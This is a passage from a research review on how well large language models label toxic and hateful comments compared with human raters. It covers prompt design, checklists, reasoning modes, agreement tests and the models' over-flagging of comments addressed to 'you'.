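A definition can also make the labels worse if it differs from the one used for the gold labels. Casanova and colleagues found that average accuracy on the same tweets varied by eight points depending on the definition. Girón and colleagues cite similar work by Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), who built definitions of hate speech from separate parts and found that adding or removing parts could substantially change zero-shot labels.

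Larger gains have come from giving a model information about the comment itself. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) summarizes a 2023 study by Roy and colleagues in which accuracy rose by 20–30% when the prompt named the targeted community and the type of hate. The models included GPT-3.5. A platform can't realistically expect this gain in moderation, because it doesn't know whom a new comment targets until someone has read it. Naming the target may also give away part of the answer.

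A platform knows which video a comment appeared under. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025) tested whether that information helps chat models label toxic comments. They labeled 4,500 YouTube and TikTok comments in Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian, 51% of them as toxic. Four chat models then labeled each comment twice, once on its own and once with a short description of the video.

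| Model | Toxic comments found (of 2,300) | False alarms (of 2,200) | F1, toxic class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,338 → 1,592 | 86 → 105 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,388 → 1,806 | 199 → 303 | 0.71 → 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,489 → 1,820 | 332 → 467 | 0.72 → 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,188 → 1,440 | 83 → 165 | 0.67 → 0.74 |

With context, every model found more toxic comments and raised more false alarms. GPT-4.1's result is the most convincing, since the model found 254 more toxic comments with only 19 more false alarms. Claude 3 Opus nearly doubled its false alarms. If only 7.6% of comments were toxic, as on the news sites in Yue and Vance's study, and the models' error rates stayed the same, context would raise GPT-4.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.61 but lower Claude 3 Opus's from 0.52 to 0.49.

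The two researchers wrote the descriptions by hand for just 15 videos. They were also the raters and knew the videos, so their descriptions gave the models some of the information behind the gold labels. An automatic summary might not pick out the same details.

### Two questions instead of one

Hakimi and colleagues tested a different change in April 2026, on German TikTok comments about immigration. Their single-question prompt asked GPT-5.2 whether a comment was anti-immigrant. Their two-question prompt asked:

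1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, for instance through hostility, stereotypes or blame for social problems?

GPT-5.2 answered both questions in one reply, and a program labeled the comment anti-immigrant only if both answers were "yes". Across 25,974 comments, the share labeled anti-immigrant fell from 30.2% to 21.8%. On the 1,200 comments with gold labels from several raters, agreement rose from 77.3% to 84.4%.

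Hakimi and colleagues think the two-question prompt stops the model from using a shortcut. When asked one broad question, the model tends to flag any comment that combines words about immigration with a negative tone. The invented comment "Our asylum system is a bureaucratic disaster" is negative and about immigration, but it doesn't portray immigrants negatively, so the answer to the second question should be "no".

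The pattern across topics supports this explanation. Among comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2 flagged 62% with one question and 34% with two, while raters flagged 33%. The flag rate changed less for comments about border control, and the model still flagged far more of them than raters did. Similar flag rates also don't guarantee that the model and raters agree on individual comments. On 38 comments about Islam, the two-question flag rate was 63%, close to the raters' 66%, but agreement fell from 68% to 50%.

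The overall match with the raters is also less exact than it looks. Raters called 21.7% of the gold comments anti-immigrant and GPT-5.2's rate was 21.8%, but these rates come from different sets of comments. Hakimi and colleagues deliberately gave raters a sample in which the single-question prompt had flagged 40% of the comments. The table compares both prompts on all 5,000 comments in that sample. Its flag rates and agreement figures are as published, and the other scores are calculated from them.

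| | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate (raters: 22.8%) | 40.0% | 28.1% |
| Agreement with raters | 76.0% | 82.6% |
| Precision | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| F1, anti-immigrant class | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The two-question prompt is better overall, but it misses more anti-immigrant comments. Weighting the sample to match the full set suggests that raters would have flagged about 19% of the 25,974 comments. The two-question prompt's rate of 21.8% is slightly high, but much closer than 30.2%. These figures are approximate because most comments in the sample had only one rater.

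The prompts differed in more than the number of questions. The single-question definition counted opposition to "immigration policies" as anti-immigrant, so a model could flag the asylum example just by following its instructions. The two-question prompt used the raters' own guidelines, in German, and asked for a one-sentence reason after each answer. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gain. A cleaner test would use the same guidelines in both prompts and vary only the number of questions.

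Hakimi and colleagues originally split the question for the human raters. In a pilot, ten people answered the single question, using the main study's written guidelines. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was only 0.175. With two questions, six raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 on 200 comments. Screening may explain some of that improvement, because the researchers had dropped two of the original eight raters, one of them for agreeing too little with the others.

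### A ten-question checklist

Girón and colleagues' xList-Hate takes the idea further, with ten questions about each text:

1. Does it target a person or group for a protected characteristic, such as race or religion?
2. Is it derogatory or hostile toward that target?
3. Does it contain a slur?
4. Does it dehumanize or vilify the target?
5. Does it blame the group for wrongdoing or social problems?
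6. Does it call for discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten harm or wish for it?
8. Does it encourage or endorse violence?
9. Does the writer endorse the message, as opposed to quoting it or joking?
10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

Each question goes to the model in a separate call, so an obvious slur can't influence the other nine answers through the conversation. The prompt includes the question's scope, a few examples with both answers and an instruction to give a short justification before the answer. Girón and colleagues say the prompts don't hint at the final label, although each one opens by calling the model an expert in hate speech detection.

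The decision tree, trained on human labels, then turns the ten answers (1,024 possible combinations) into a probability of hate speech, and a moderator can trace how it reached a label. One rap lyric that contained slurs and described a killing had the gold label "hateful", but the model answered that the writer was quoting, and the tree narrowly labeled the text as not hateful.

Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with a zero-shot prompt that asked directly whether a text was hate speech. They tested the checklist only with trees trained on other datasets and averaged the results. The table gives AUC for five of their eight models and three of their five datasets, with the zero-shot score first.

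| Model | HateXplain | Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) | HateCheck (written test cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 → 0.80 | 0.80 → 0.88 | 0.84 → 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 → 0.61 | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.85 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.88 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 → 0.80 | 0.81 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.93 |

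Among models with at least 3 billion parameters, the checklist scored higher in every comparison except Llama 3.1 8B on Stormfront. The smallest model gained little or got worse, perhaps because it couldn't answer the individual questions reliably. Because these are AUC scores, the gains can't come from a better flag rate. They also can't come from fixing unusable replies, because the zero-shot scores used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

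The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the question. The checklist prompts included examples and explanations that the zero-shot prompt lacked, and the tree was trained on human labels, though from other datasets. Giving the single question the same kind of help would show how much the ten questions add.

On unfamiliar datasets, the checklist with Gemma 3 27B had a higher average AUC than full fine-tuning when the training labels came from HateXplain (0.883 vs. 0.864), but a lower one when they came from Measuring Hate Speech (0.870 vs. 0.889).

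Ten questions may be more than the method needs. The trees relied mostly on the questions about dehumanization, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement, and made little use of those about a protected target, hostility and likely harm. Girón and colleagues suggest that dehumanization already implies a target and a hostile tone. Dropping redundant questions would save a lot of computing time. On a single graphics card, Mistral Small 24B took 1.2 seconds to answer all ten questions for one text, so a million comments would take about two weeks.

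### Reasoning before answering

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user instructs a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Many newer models have a reasoning mode that produces this reasoning without a special prompt. In principle, this step could help a model identify that a slur is part of a quotation or that a complaint is about a policy.

There is little evidence for chain-of-thought prompting. Edman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Guo and colleagues in which adding definitions or chain-of-thought instructions gave promising results, but adding few-shot examples made the results worse. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic consider the technique's value for sarcasm and cultural references largely unstudied, and they didn't test it. The checklist's short justifications may have contributed to its gains, but Girón and colleagues didn't test the checklist without them.

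Hakimi and colleagues ran the most direct test of a reasoning mode. They gave Qwen3.5-122B, a large open model from 2026, the same two-question prompt with reasoning on and off.

| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with gold labels (1,200 comments) | 80.3% | 78.9% |
| Flag rate (25,974 comments) | 30.6% | 32.0% |
| Computing time | 26 GPU-hours | 2.5 GPU-hours |

With reasoning, the model agreed with the raters on about 17 more comments out of 1,200, a difference small enough to be chance, and used ten times as much computing. Reasoning also made no consistent difference to classifiers trained on the labels. Changing the model mattered more, since GPT-5.2 agreed with the raters on 84.4% of comments with the same prompt.

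This result comes from one model on one task, and the prompt asked for a short reason after each answer even with reasoning off. Reasoning might help more with a single broad question, where the model would have to separate the topic from the hostility by itself. GPT-5-mini's results in the HIPPO comparison don't show whether reasoning helps, because Edman and colleagues ran the model only at its default, medium level of reasoning.

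## Do models agree with people as well as people agree with one another?

People often disagree about abusive language, so a model's agreement with them means little unless we know how well they agree with one another. The Wikipedia raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45. For the German TikTok comments, Hakimi and colleagues measured 0.49 on comments labeled by all six raters and 0.43 on comments labeled by three. These raters agreed more on whether a comment mentioned immigrants or immigration (0.57 to 0.59) than on whether it portrayed them negatively (0.43 to 0.49).

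Agreement in other corpora varies around these values. Hakimi and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.38 for German tweets about the refugee crisis. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, report 0.53 for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and 0.72 for ConvAbuse, a set of conversations between people and chatbots.

Hakimi and colleagues also had an expert label 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority at a kappa of 0.73 and with individual raters at an average of 0.65, while the raters agreed with one another at 0.47. The first two figures suggest that the majority is a better guide to an expert's view than a single rater is. The gap between 0.65 and 0.47 is harder to interpret because kappa tends to be higher when the classes are more balanced, and the published scores imply that about a third of the expert's sample was anti-immigrant,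 compared with 21.7% of all the gold comments.

### Why a perfect model would still lose points

Suppose each rater has an 85% chance of giving a comment the label most people would give it, and raters make mistakes independently. Even a perfect annotator, one that always gives that label, would disagree with each rater on about 15% of comments.

| Gold label comes from | Score of a typical rater | Score of a perfect annotator |
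|---|---|---|
| one other rater | 74.5% | 85% |
| majority of three others | 81% | 94% |
| majority of five others | 83% | 97% |

A majority label is steadier than one rater's label because a single rater's mistake rarely changes it. The common comparison of a model's agreement with the majority to two raters' agreement with each other therefore favors the model. Suppose two raters agree on 74.5% of comments and a model agrees with a three-person majority on 80%. A typical rater would agree with that majority on 81%, slightly more than the model does.

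In practice, raters disagree more about some comments than others. If 60% of people would call a certain comment an attack, a majority vote among three raters will label it an attack only 65% of the time, and a vote among eleven only 75%. The gold label for such comments depends heavily on which raters happened to vote.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that a fine-tuned BERT matched the gold label on about 80% of HateXplain posts when raters had agreed and 58% when they had not. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels left the gap at 22 points. Disputed posts are probably harder to classify, but some of the gap would remain for any model, because different raters would have produced different gold labels.

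### How many raters is a classifier worth?

Wulczyn and colleagues designed a comparison that accounts for this. They collected 20 ratings for each of 8,000 Wikipedia comments, half from the random sample and half from around blocks. For each comment, they put ten ratings in a "truth" group and drew between one and ten of the others for a "prediction" group. They used the prediction group's average vote as a score, like a classifier's output. They measured how well each score predicted the truth group's majority (AUC) and its vote share (rank correlation), and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

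| Source of the score | AUC | Rank correlation with vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater | 88.5% | 0.54 |
| 3 raters | 95.5% | 0.65 |
| 5 raters | 97.1% | 0.68 |
| 10 raters | 98.5% | 0.71 |
| 2017 classifier | 97.2% | 0.66 |

Wulczyn and colleagues concluded that their classifier was as good as a pool of three raters, the largest pool that it clearly beat on both measures. On AUC alone, it matched a pool of five. Most of the benefit of pooling came from the first few raters, and even ten raters did not perfectly predict the vote shares of another ten.

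The AUC comparison slightly favors the classifier. Three yes-or-no votes can produce only four scores, so many comments tie, and a tie between an attack and a harmless comment counts as half a success. The classifier's scores run continuously from 0 to 1 and rarely tie. A chat model that answers with a single letter would have the same disadvantage as a single rater, so a fair test by this method should use the model's token probabilities or a 0-to-100 rating.

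### One rater against the others

A simpler method scores each rater against the majority of the comment's other raters, then scores the model the same way. On Civil Comments, a human rater reached a kappa of 0.43, and both Claude models scored lower.

GPT-5.2 did better on the TikTok comments. Of the 5,000 comments that Hakimi and colleagues gave to raters, 3,800 had a single rater each. The published totals imply that GPT-5.2, using the two-question prompt, agreed with the rater on about 82% of these comments, with a kappa of roughly 0.53. Two raters also agreed with each other about 82% of the time, judging by their kappa of 0.47 at this base rate. The two estimates come from different comments in the same corpus, but they suggest that GPT-5.2 was about as good as another crowdworker.

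It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority as often as the expert did. The expert matched the majority on 88.3% of the 120 comments, and GPT-5.2 matched it on 84.4% of all 1,200. With so few comments, the expert's true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 93%, a range that includes GPT-5.2's rate.

GPT-5.2 may have agreed more closely with its raters than the Claude models did with theirs because the TikTok guidelines were more specific than the Civil Comments definition of toxicity.

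### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the idea of comparing one rater with the others into a statistical test. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all labeled.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that rater and the model match the remaining raters. Suppose four raters label a comment "attack", "attack", "attack" and "harmless", and the model labels it "attack". When the test leaves out the fourth rater, the model matches all three remaining raters and the fourth rater matches none, so the model wins. When it leaves out the first rater, the model and that rater each match two of the other three, so they tie, which counts as a win for both.

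For each rater, the researcher calculates the share of comments the model wins or ties and the share the rater wins or ties. The model beats the rater if its share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.10 for crowdworkers and 0.20 for experts, reasoning that a slightly worse annotator may be worth using because a model's labels are cheaper. The model passes if, after correction for multiple tests, it beats at least half of the raters.

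Calderon and colleagues prove that an annotator that always gave the majority label would never lose a comparison. The test therefore favors models that predict the consensus over models that behave like an individual person. When raters disagree a lot, chance affects each comparison more and a model is less likely to pass.

Calderon and colleagues found that at least one model passed the test on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompting, but none of the datasets concerned abusive language. The basic test would also be risky to use where abuse is rare. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, where 0.9% are attacks, an annotator that flagged nothing would tie with the human annotators on almost every comment and could easily pass. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels.

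The test also requires the same people to label all the items, which crowdworkers rarely do. In November 2026, the same three researchers and others published AltRA-Test, which removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each comment, calculates alpha, replaces one of the three ratings with the model's label and calculates alpha again. After doing this for many random resamples of the comments, it passes the model if at least 95% of them satisfy

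α(two raters and the model) > α(three raters) − 0.1 × (1 − α(three raters))

Because alpha corrects for chance, a model can no longer pass by flagging nothing. In simulations, an annotator that always gave the most common label passed only when human agreement was close to zero.

Omar and colleagues ran this test on 300 items from each of 20 datasets, two of which contain abusive language. The table gives alpha for the three labels when the model was prompted to reason first.

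| Labels come from | Measuring Hate Speech | ConvAbuse |
|---|---|---|
| three raters | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| two raters and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| two raters and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| two raters and GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| two raters and GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| two raters and Gemma 3 12B | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| two raters and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.58 |

On ConvAbuse, replacing a rater with Gemini 3.1 Pro left agreement about the same. On Measuring Hate Speech, none of the eleven models passed with this prompt. The two best models narrowly failed. Their alpha fell to 0.50, which is above the formula's minimum of about 0.48, but 300 comments were too few to rule out a larger fall. Their failure therefore doesn't prove that they were worse than a rater.

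The models differ more than their alphas do, since two of the three labels used to calculate each alpha are still human. The model's label is in only two of the three possible pairs. If alpha is roughly the average agreement over those three pairs, agreement with a rater on Measuring Hate Speech was about 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 0.37 for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 0.53 between two raters.

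Even if a model passed the test, it could share mistakes with the raters that the test can't detect, as Omar and colleagues point out. It could also match the raters as a whole without matching every demographic group among them.

### Early claims and the Bangla study

According to Hakimi and colleagues' summary, Gilardi and colleagues reported in 2023 that ChatGPT was more accurate than crowdworkers on several text-labeling tasks, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Accuracy was measured against labels from trained annotators, so the result does not show whether ChatGPT could replace one of those annotators. Crowdworkers may score lower on such a test because they understand the task differently from the trained annotators.

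Later results on abuse are more mixed, and the most negative is from *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026). The researchers collected 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students sorted the comments into six classes: sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda and not hateful. The researchers then tested 17 models, all old by the standards of late 2026, and rated none "human-like".

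The standard for that rating was very high. For the top classification score, a model needed an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85 each. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of about 0.75 to 0.77 in most conditions, much higher than the 0.47 between two TikTok raters, though the labels and base rates differ. Hasan and colleagues say they based their thresholds on a study in which 55 people labeled 100 comments, but they don't report how well those people agreed. Perhaps few people would have earned the rating either.

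The models' F1 scores, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, were much lower than their kappas. The models had particular trouble with the "offensive" class, which overlaps with the others. When Hasan and colleagues removed it, the F1 of the smallest Gemini 1.5 Flash model rose from about 0.42 to 0.94. The models may have been much better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones than at telling one kind of hate from another.

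These figures come from the paper's tables, which don't always match its text. For instance, GPT-4o mini's kappa in one condition is 0.42 in the text but 0.60 in the table. The study is good evidence that several older models were poor annotators of Bangla (GPT-3.5 Turbo's kappa was about 0.2), but it doesn't show that the best models were worse than people.

### How stable are a model's labels?

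Repeating the same prompt changed only 2.4% of Claude Haiku 5.5's flags in Yue and Vance's test, but changing the prompt can have a much larger effect. Hasan and colleagues wrote four prompts for their comments about gender: a one-line instruction, a longer statement of the goal, a list of instructions, and instructions with examples. The table gives each model's kappa with the gold labels.

| Model | One line | Goal | List | Examples |
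|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

As the prompt grew more detailed, the performance of OpenAI's o1 barely changed, while Gemini 2.0 Flash got steadily worse. Qwen2.5 7B went from almost useless to nearly as good as o1 with a slightly longer prompt, so a researcher's conclusion about Qwen could depend heavily on which wording they tried.

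The prompts also assigned the model an identity, such as "journalist" or "not a journalist". This should not affect the label if the annotator is supposed to apply a fixed rule. The mismatch rate between those two identities was 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2% for Llama 3.3 70B.

A stable model can also be consistently wrong, and pooling its answers won't fix that. When Omar and colleagues took the majority of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to three prompts for each comment in Measuring Hate Speech, alpha stayed at 0.50. Pooling people's answers can help because different people make different mistakes. On Wikipedia, using three people instead of one raised the AUC from 88.5% to 95.5%.

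### Can a model predict a split vote?

A platform may want to know which comments people would disagree about so that it can send them to a human moderator. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether large language models can predict such disagreement, using five datasets that include the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of posts from Gab.

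One study compared two ways of using a language model to estimate the share of raters who would call a post hateful. The first asked the model ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. The second asked directly for the percentage. Asking for the percentage tracked rater disagreement better in 95% of 120 paired comparisons. Repeated answers mostly reflect the model's confidence in its own choice, which may have little to do with how divided people are. Counting answers predicted the majority label better.

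Ni and colleagues used two measures. The first is the correlation between the predicted and actual variance of raters' votes. If a share p of raters calls a post hateful, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest when they split evenly. The second measure is the average gap between the predicted and actual share, in percentage points. The table gives results for 1,000 random Gab posts and for 200 disputed ones, where the minority was between a third and half of the raters. The language models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters, and each of their cells shows the best result at any size without examples in the prompt.

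| Method | Correlation, random posts | Gap, random posts | Gap, disputed posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, an encoder tuned on vote shares | 0.55 | 11.5 | 25.6 |
| ModernBERT, an encoder tuned on vote shares | 0.43 | 14.1 | 24.6 |
| Chat models, direct answer | 0.46 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| Chat models, reasoning prompt | 0.40 | 16.4 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models | 0.43 | 14.8 | 20.4 |

DeBERTa did best on random posts, but it had been trained on thousands of posts with several human votes each. It did worst on the disputed posts, perhaps because it had learned that most posts get few "hateful" votes. The chat models came closer on the disputed posts, but none of the results in the table is impressive for those posts. The actual share of "hateful" votes on each one lies between a third and two-thirds, so always answering "50%" would be off by at most 16.7 points.

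Across all five datasets, the reasoning models did worse on disputed items than chat models built from the same base models. They did better in only 18% of 50 comparisons, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1's prediction differed from its chat counterpart's. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's response relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat model's response took into account how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. DeepSeek trained R1 largely on mathematics and coding problems with one correct answer, which may explain the assumption. Newer reasoning models may behave differently.

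A classifier's confidence is not a safe substitute for a prediction of how annotators' votes would split. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a BERT model on majority labels. When it mislabeled posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, its confidence averaged 71%. A platform that sent only low-confidence posts to moderators would have missed many of those errors.

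## Do chat models call too much speech toxic?

Chat models flag far more news comments as toxic than people do. In Yue and Vance's October 2026 study, raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample, and Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57%. Many of the false alarms are comments that address someone as "you".

Results on other text are mixed. Raters called 15% of one set of Reddit posts toxic, while eight chat models given the same prompt flagged between 8% and 29%. In a Bengali test, four models missed most of the hate speech that people found.

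### One thousand news comments

Haiku flagged 65% of the toxic news comments and 18.8% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 comments, about 76 are toxic and 924 are harmless. Haiku would flag 49 of the toxic comments and 174 of the harmless ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

The table takes the error rates that Yue and Vance measured and applies them to the same 1,000 comments. The last row compares one rater with the majority of the others.

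| Annotator | Toxic comments found (of 76) | False alarms (of 924) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, option letter | 49 | 174 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, option letter | 57 | 214 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability above 0.5 | 70 | 500 | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, highest 0-to-100 ratings | 28 | 48 | 37% |
| One human rater | 45 | 60 | 43% |

More than half of the human rater's flags are also wrong by this standard, so a model's precision shouldn't be expected to be close to 100%. But Haiku raises nearly three times as many false alarms as the rater while finding only slightly more toxic comments.

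A stricter cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more toxic comments. Yue and Vance flagged only the comments that Haiku rated most toxic, setting the number of flags equal to the number of comments the raters had called toxic. False alarms fell from 174 to 48, but the number of toxic comments found also fell, from 49 to 28, and most of the remaining flags were still wrong. A platform that flagged only the comments Haiku called "very toxic" would flag about nine in 1,000. Roughly half of those flags would be right, but the platform would miss 94% of the toxic comments.

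A lower bar for toxicity than the majority of raters use probably doesn't fully explain Haiku's higher rate. If a comment counted as toxic whenever at least 30% of its raters said so, the raters' rate would rise only to 14.3%, still well below Haiku's.

### The word "you"

Yue and Vance found that the chat models' false alarms rise steeply with the number of second-person words in a comment. They counted "you", "your", "yourself" and similar forms, including the "you" that means people in general. The table shows the share of harmless comments that each annotator flagged. Detoxify's threshold was set so that it flagged the same share of comments as the raters did.

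| Second-person words | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Detoxify | One rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.1% | 16.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| four or more | 50.9% | 51.5% | 8.4% | 10.0% |

The pattern also appeared among comments of similar length, so it isn't explained by longer comments having more room for both "you" and insults. About 40% of the harmless comments contain a second-person word, and by these rates, those comments account for roughly 60% of Haiku's false alarms.

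People often say "you" when they disagree or ask a pointed question, so the models might be reacting to the disagreement or the question rather than to the word itself. To test this, Yue and Vance used a fixed rule to replace "you" with "they" or "them" and "your" with "their", leaving the rest of each comment unchanged. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not "I recommend they also read this awesome article".

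They also ran the experiment in reverse, on comments that contained "they" but no "you". The table gives flag rates before and after the edit for comments that fewer than a fifth of raters had called toxic.

| Edit | Comments | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "you" to "they" | replies to other replies | 28.4% → 19.5% | 33.6% → 21.9% |
| "you" to "they" | opening comments | 22.7% → 19.9% | 21.9% → 18.1% |
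| "they" to "you" | replies to other replies | 9.8% → 14.6% | 13.8% → 20.1% |
| "they" to "you" | opening comments | 17.0% → 22.1% | 17.6% → 23.6% |

Removing "you" lowered the flag rate in every group, and adding it raised the rate. The rule sometimes produced broken English, such as "them're", which might have affected the labels. Yue and Vance therefore had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once addressing the person as "you" and once in the third person, while keeping its tone and politeness. Among the replies to other replies, Haiku flagged 26.7% of the "you" versions and 18.1% of the third-person versions, nearly the same difference as with the rule.

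The word "you" affects the labels, but it explains only a small part of the over-flagging. When Yue and Vance removed the second-person words from all 24,116 comments that had them in their 5% sample, Haiku's flag rate on harmless comments fell from 18.8% to 15.8%. In the example of 1,000 comments, that would remove about 28 of the 174 false alarms. Before the rewrite, Haiku flagged harmless comments with a "you" 16.3 percentage points more often than those without one, and the rewrite narrowed that gap by 7.7 points. The rest of the gap presumably comes from what tends to accompany "you", such as disagreement. Haiku also flags harmless comments without a "you" about twice as often as a single rater does.

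A stricter threshold does not remove the bias against second-person language. Even when they flagged only as many comments as the raters did, all seven language models were 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment if it contained at least four second-person words as if it contained none. Haiku's ratio was 4.1 with option letters and 5.1 with the stricter ratings. The false alarms became fewer but more concentrated on people addressing one another. Replies contain "you" more often than opening comments do, so the bias can also create a false trend in a study of how conversations develop.

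Changing the instructions made little difference to how much Haiku flagged.

| Change to Haiku's prompt or settings | Share flagged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 0.25 |
| Told that addressing someone is not in itself toxic | 20.4% | 0.25 |
| Definitions reworded to avoid "you" | 22.6% | 0.24 |
| Eight labeled examples | 22.8% | 0.27 |
| Sixteen labeled examples | 26.3% | 0.24 |
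| Extended thinking | 24.0% | 0.23 |

Every version flagged at least 2.7 times as many comments as the raters did. A direct warning about the bias removed less than a tenth of the flags. Extended thinking slightly increased the number of flags, which fits the weak results for reasoning modes on other abuse tasks.

### Did the raters miss the rudeness?

Some of these false alarms may be the raters' mistakes. Yue and Vance list twelve short comments that no rater called toxic and that Haiku stopped flagging after the pronoun change. The article recommendation is harmless, but most of the rest are curt or rude. One reads "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which is a personal attack by any ordinary definition. Haiku correctly flagged it. Clearing the version with "they" was arguably a mistake, although an insult about an absent person may be less likely to drive anyone out of a discussion.

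Yue and Vance checked whether the models were detecting real hostility that the raters had overlooked. They began with harmless comments that no rater had marked as toxic or as having a specific problem such as an insult or threat. These made up 73% of all harmless comments. Among these, Haiku flagged 8.3% of comments without a second-person word and 42.9% of those with four or more. Most comments had only four raters, so all of a comment's raters could have missed a mild insult, but it seems much less likely that they missed one in more than two-fifths of the comments with four or more second-person words.

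Labels from raters who saw more context are stronger evidence. The original raters judged each comment alone, so they could not tell whether a "you" continued a quarrel. Xenos and colleagues had earlier had some of the replies relabeled by people who also saw the comment being answered. Of the 9,903 replies that Yue and Vance could use, these raters called 1.2% toxic, while the original raters called 7.2% toxic. If the second-person replies hid hostility that only context revealed, the raters who saw context should have called more replies toxic.

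Context had the opposite effect on the models. Across all replies, Haiku's flag rate rose from 22.4% to 30.9% when it was shown the earlier comment, and Sonnet's rose from 27.6% to 30.0% on the smaller sample. The two groups of human raters may have differed in other ways, so context may not account for the whole fall in their flag rate from 7.2% to 1.2%. Still, the human labels provide no evidence that Haiku's extra flags were justified.

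The problem might also come from the definition of toxicity, since "rude" and "disrespectful" can be interpreted in many ways. Yue and Vance therefore tested Haiku on four other corpora, asking both the toxicity question and the question that matched each corpus's gold labels. The table shows how many percentage points more often each annotator flagged harmless comments with a second-person word than those without one. "Harmless" means free of whatever the gold labels mark.

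| Corpus | Gold label marks | Haiku, toxicity question | Haiku, matching question | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | toxicity | 16.9 | 16.9 | 3.0 |
| Wikipedia conversations | personal attack | 16.5 | 7.8 | 0.6 |
| Reddit threads | abuse | 11.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Reddit conversations | hate speech | 23.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Gab conversations | hate speech | 28.4 | 5.9 | 15.6 |

Asking the matching question reduced the gap by at least half in each of these four corpora, but didn't close it. The Wikipedia result is especially relevant because personal attacks are often aimed at the person addressed, so raters looking specifically for them should have caught any in "you" comments that toxicity raters overlook. Among the comments these raters had cleared, Haiku still flagged second-person comments 7.8 points more often.

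That figure may overstate the error. Because the Wikipedia gold labels require a unanimous vote, some of Haiku's extra flags could be on comments that two of the three raters called attacks. To exclude obvious cases, Yue and Vance looked only at the harmless comments in the lower half of Detoxify's scores. Given the toxicity question, Haiku flagged those with three or more second-person words 12.7 times as often as those with none. Detoxify misses implicit insults, so this check can't rule out that some of the flagged comments were attacks.

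Together, these tests make it unlikely that rudeness the first raters overlooked explains most of the bias. A more direct test would mix the comments that Haiku flagged and the first raters cleared with ordinary harmless ones, and have new raters judge them all without knowing which were which.

Haiku showed little of this bias in conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless messages address the other party. It flagged messages with and without a second-person word at almost the same rate. Perhaps the models treat "you" as a sign of confrontation mainly in public discussions, but nobody has tested that explanation.

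### Older models and missing context

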